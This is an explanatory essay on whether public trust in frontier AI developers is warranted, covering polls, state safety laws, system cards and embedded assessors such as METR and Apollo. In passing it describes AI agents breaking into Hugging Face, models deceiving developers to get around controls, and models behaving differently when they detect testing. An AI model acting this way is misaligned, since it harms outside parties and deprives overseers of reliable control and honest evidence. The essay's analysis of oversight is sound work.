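Reporters could test Amsterdam's welfare model because the city gave them the code and ran their tests on real applications. Outsiders have much less access to the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. These companies are private, so public records laws don't cover their files, and no city council votes on their contracts. Lawmakers and campaigners have still asked them for much the same things residents asked of the police: published rules, reports of failures, independent checks and a say for the public.

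### Low trust in companies and in regulators

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, surveyed 5,119 US adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew asked how much confidence they had in "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly" and in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*). The Next Web reports that 59% had little or no confidence in the companies. The figure for the government was 67%, up from 62% in 2024.

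Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found even less trust in "the leaders of AI companies". Only 3% of Americans trusted them a lot and 21% some, while 29% answered not so much and 45% not at all. The 74% who had little or no trust can't be compared directly with Pew's 59%, because people may think worse of leaders than of companies, and trust is not quite the same as confidence. Between the two polls, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That may well have lowered trust, but these polls can't show by how much.

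Low confidence in government is a problem for Knowles and Richards's argument that people will trust AI once a competent regulator stands behind it, because two-thirds of Americans doubt the regulator too. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), but they had little confidence in either party to manage it (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

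Survey answers about regulators may also have little to do with regulation. Democrats are now more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. Pew calls this a shift, and the White House changed hands between Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys. Many respondents were probably expressing their feelings about the administration. If so, a better-designed regulator would not change the results much.

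Some people use AI chatbots despite having little or no confidence in the companies that make them. In the Pew survey, about 49% of adults use chatbots, and 44% use ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier. Since 59% have little or no confidence in the companies, at least 8% of adults belong to both groups, and the real overlap is probably much larger. Asking a chatbot for a recipe only requires trusting it with recipes. People can also refuse to use a chatbot, but they can't opt out of the risks a company creates when its agents attack somebody else's computers.

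None of these polls measured whether a particular form of oversight changes trust. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but people may want oversight because they distrust the companies and intend to keep distrusting them. To measure an effect, researchers would need an experiment, such as showing an outside assessor's report to a random half of respondents. The nearest evidence is the Belgian experiment on government AI, in which promised safeguards made hardly any difference.

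### Five questions to ask of any mechanism

Without measurements, the best that one can do is to work out whether a mechanism *could* produce warranted trust. The police and city cases suggest five questions:

1. What does the developer disclose?
2. Who chooses what goes into the disclosure?
3. Who checks it?
4. Can bad news come out?
5. What happens if it does?

San Diego's annual reports could lead to real consequences, for example, but the police chose what went into them.

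### Safety frameworks and incident reports

In a safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, how capable a model must be before it needs stronger precautions, and what those precautions are. Developers began publishing frameworks voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to do so since January 2026. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require the same of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027.

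The developer writes the framework, so it chooses the tests, thresholds and precautions. A published framework, like a published police policy, is weak evidence of good conduct. It is even weaker evidence when the law requires every large developer to publish one, and readers then have to judge the contents.

California's bill goes further than voluntary frameworks by forbidding developers to make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks or whether they follow their frameworks. This lets the state hold a company to its framework, but it also gives companies an incentive to promise less, so that they have fewer commitments to break.

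Incident reports are meant to reveal bad news, but they go to the state. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary, without company names, starting in 2027. Officials need this information quickly and might get less of it if every report were public. However, residents can't use a summary without company names to judge which developer to trust.

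The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. As enacted, California's bill covers four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and death or injury results.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come about.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

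A break-in by AI agents that injures nobody could fall outside all four. The public still learned a great deal about the attack on Hugging Face, but the victim was another company that could report it. Many failures inside a developer would have no outside victim to do so. For those, whistleblowers may be the best source, and California's law protects them.

The penalties are small. In New York, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which the smallest company covered by the law, with $500 million in annual revenue, brings in every 18 hours or so. A fine may still do a developer more harm than the lost money, since lawyers, investors and customers would read the findings behind it.

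Of the three states, only Illinois will require independent audits, which will be annual from 2028. It is the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The value of these audits will depend on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework can approve a company whose framework demands little. Auditors may also be lenient if developers choose and pay them. A voluntary federal accord may bring in outside auditors sooner. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire them by the end of that month.

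### System cards

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the tests that staff and outsiders ran, the results and the safeguards. System cards can be long and include much unflattering detail. They are far more informative than a police transparency portal, and specialists read them.

The developer still chooses which results to include. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had worked with outside testers including METR, Apollo Research and two governments' AI safety institutes. OpenAI reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". The policy seems reasonable, since some findings would help people misuse a model. But suppose two developers each commission ten outside tests, and one model passes nine while the other passes five. If each company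 publishes five results of its choosing, both can publish five passes. A reader who doesn't know how many tests were run can't tell the companies apart.

Some outside groups try to fix this by choosing the questions themselves. Stanford CRFM, for instance, asks every developer in the index behind its *Anthropic Transparency Report* which of seven methods it uses to acquire training data, from crawling the web to having models generate it. This is an improvement, because a company that leaves the answer blank now looks evasive. But the index scores how much companies disclose, so a company can still earn points by fully describing a bad practice or by giving a false answer that Stanford cannot check.

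Developers also publish risk reports, which argue that their current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the public version of one such report, in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. The public sentence was not false, but it would have left readers more certain than the company was, and nobody outside could have known this if an evaluator had not read the private version.

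System cards also describe a model at one moment, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and too narrow, because much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Models may also recognize that they are being tested and change their behavior.

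### METR inside Anthropic

Outside assessors need internal access to see how a developer behaves between releases. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators therefore see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude, which Jacovi and Miller describe as trust "by proxy".

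Anthropic's terms for METR, an outside assessor, are generous by the industry's standards. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news article, that METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compared them to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The company can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

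METR has less power than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and they report to an authority that can restrict its business. METR works in Anthropic's offices by invitation and can't penalize the company. However, bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential, whereas METR's purpose is to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much readers can see of an outside assessment. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Under the terms METR describes for this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than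 the narrow categories in the October announcement.

Earlier redactions had been minor. In a March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, METR (2026) counted five, and thought that disclosing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much about the risk. The difference probably arises because evidence about how fast AI is improving Anthropic's research bears on one of the most serious risks and is also what a competitor would most like to know. Redaction will tend to be heaviest where serious risk and competitive value coincide, so outside readers may have the least information about the most serious risks.

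The chair of the House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27, 2026. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied a week later that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company keeps under review.

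So the public must rely on METR's judgment. METR has published unfavorable findings about companies that gave it access, as METR (2026) did in May, which is some evidence that it can report bad news. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But they do depend on it for access. An evaluator that expects to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, and readers can't see what it left out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a second evaluator can repeat a test inside the company, the public no longer has to rely on one group's judgment.

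### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The work is worthwhile and the groups are credible, but the access is narrower than Altman had led people to expect. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, says the lab's access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

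| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Tools similar to those of the company's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and any result about internal-only models |
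| What the assessor can say about it | Whether the redaction was justified | How it affects the conclusions | Whether it meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Of the other two assessors, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work and notes a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it does little to inform the public.

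Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Talking to employees helps because assessors won't ask for a document about a problem they don't know exists.

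Apollo may also have difficulty publishing what employees say in those conversations. Its terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, let it use such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, but no surviving record shows the gap and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't report the gap. It can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers learn that information is missing but not what it is. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to make such disclosures "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

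The restriction on Transluce may matter most. Its staff will get access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish any results about such models. If Apollo is right that the gravest risks arise while a company is using a model internally, the published results will cover only models for which those risks have mostly passed. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company and could presumably act on them, but the public will still have to trust the committee.

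OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers routinely give software companies such a delay so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The delay suits security flaws better than findings about a company's judgment. Telling the public in March that a company ignored a warning in December doesn't help anyone exploit a flaw, and a long delay can make the news irrelevant.

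In a statement to NPR, OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. This response is fair up to a point, since the company started the pilots voluntarily. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot and will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a dispute. OpenAI's pilots are temporary, but they do include a route for disputes, from a contact at the company up to its executives and the board committee.

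None of the published terms requires a company to delay a release, pause training or do anything else in response to a bad report from an assessor such as METR or Apollo. Pressure to act would have to come from regulators, customers, employees or the company's own board.

### Asking the public what AI should do

Assessors judge a developer's behavior by standards that someone else has set. In 2023, two developers experimented with letting the public help set those standards.

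Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on written principles, which it calls a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements on Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements, and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the statements with wide support into a "public" constitution and found that about half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

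They then trained two small models in the same way except for the constitution. The model with the public's principles did as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less bias in a test covering nine social characteristics. The experiment answered the practical objection that rules written by a crowd would produce a worse model.

The participants' votes decided what went into an experimental model, and Anthropic then decided which of their ideas to keep. It did not adopt the public constitution for its products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution written by its own staff.

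In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries, $100,000 each to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It said from the start that it did not intend the experiments to be binding for the time being. In January 2024 it promised to form a new team to build the ideas into its own work. The main public result came in August 2025, when OpenAI reported in *Collective alignment* that it had asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge chatbot answers on contested subjects. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the Spec, and where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and left others alone.

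OpenAI's consultation achieved more than most, because specific wording changed and the company explained why. But OpenAI chose the participants, the questions and which disagreements counted, so the input wasn't binding. San Diego's privacy board and Amsterdam's Participation Council had no veto either, but they worked in public, where reporters could call their members and campaigners remembered their advice. People who take part in an hour-long survey have no comparable way to object if a company ignores them.

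A developer could keep control of its training decisions and still commit, before a vote, to either adopt any principle that passes a certain threshold or publish its reasons for refusing. The Belgian experiment on citizen panels suggests that the developer would lose support if it refused, which gives the commitment some force.

### Where the police evidence applies

Some findings about police forces should also apply to AI developers. Like the police departments that used Flock, a developer can publish an inaccurate account of its own systems in good faith. If staff respond to review as police officers seem to, having assessors inside a company may make staff more careful even if nobody reads the assessors' report. This effect should be strongest when staff don't know which logs the assessors will check.

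The procedural justice trials are a poor guide to trust in AI companies, because most people deal only with a company's product. About a quarter of American adults use a chatbot daily, and it lets them talk at length, explains itself and is nearly always courteous. Tyler's theory predicts that such treatment builds trust. If one friendly visit could improve opinions of the New Haven police, daily conversation with a friendly program might do more for the company behind it. That trust would be unwarranted where safety is concerned, since the chatbot would be just as polite if the company stopped monitoring its agents.

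Incident counts are also less informative for AI developers than for police. Researchers in Washington, DC, could compare hundreds of force reports, but there are too few AI developers to run a trial, and the worst failures are rare. A developer with a 26% chance of a serious incident each quarter would still have about a one in twenty chance of going ten quarters without one (0.74 to the tenth power is 0.05). A clean record over two and a half years therefore can't rule out quite a dangerous operator. Outsiders also need evidence about procedures, and for frontier developers most of that evidence is inside the company.

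In another respect, AI developers are easier to oversee than local police. There are only a few frontier developers, and a report about one of them can become national news, whereas few New Yorkers could have noticed a change in how their local officers behaved. NPR reported that METR's assessment of Anthropic's research alarmed people in the field and led to calls for new regulation. The assessment reached the public through legislators and specialists who had a reason to read it, and they could read only the parts that Anthropic had not redacted.
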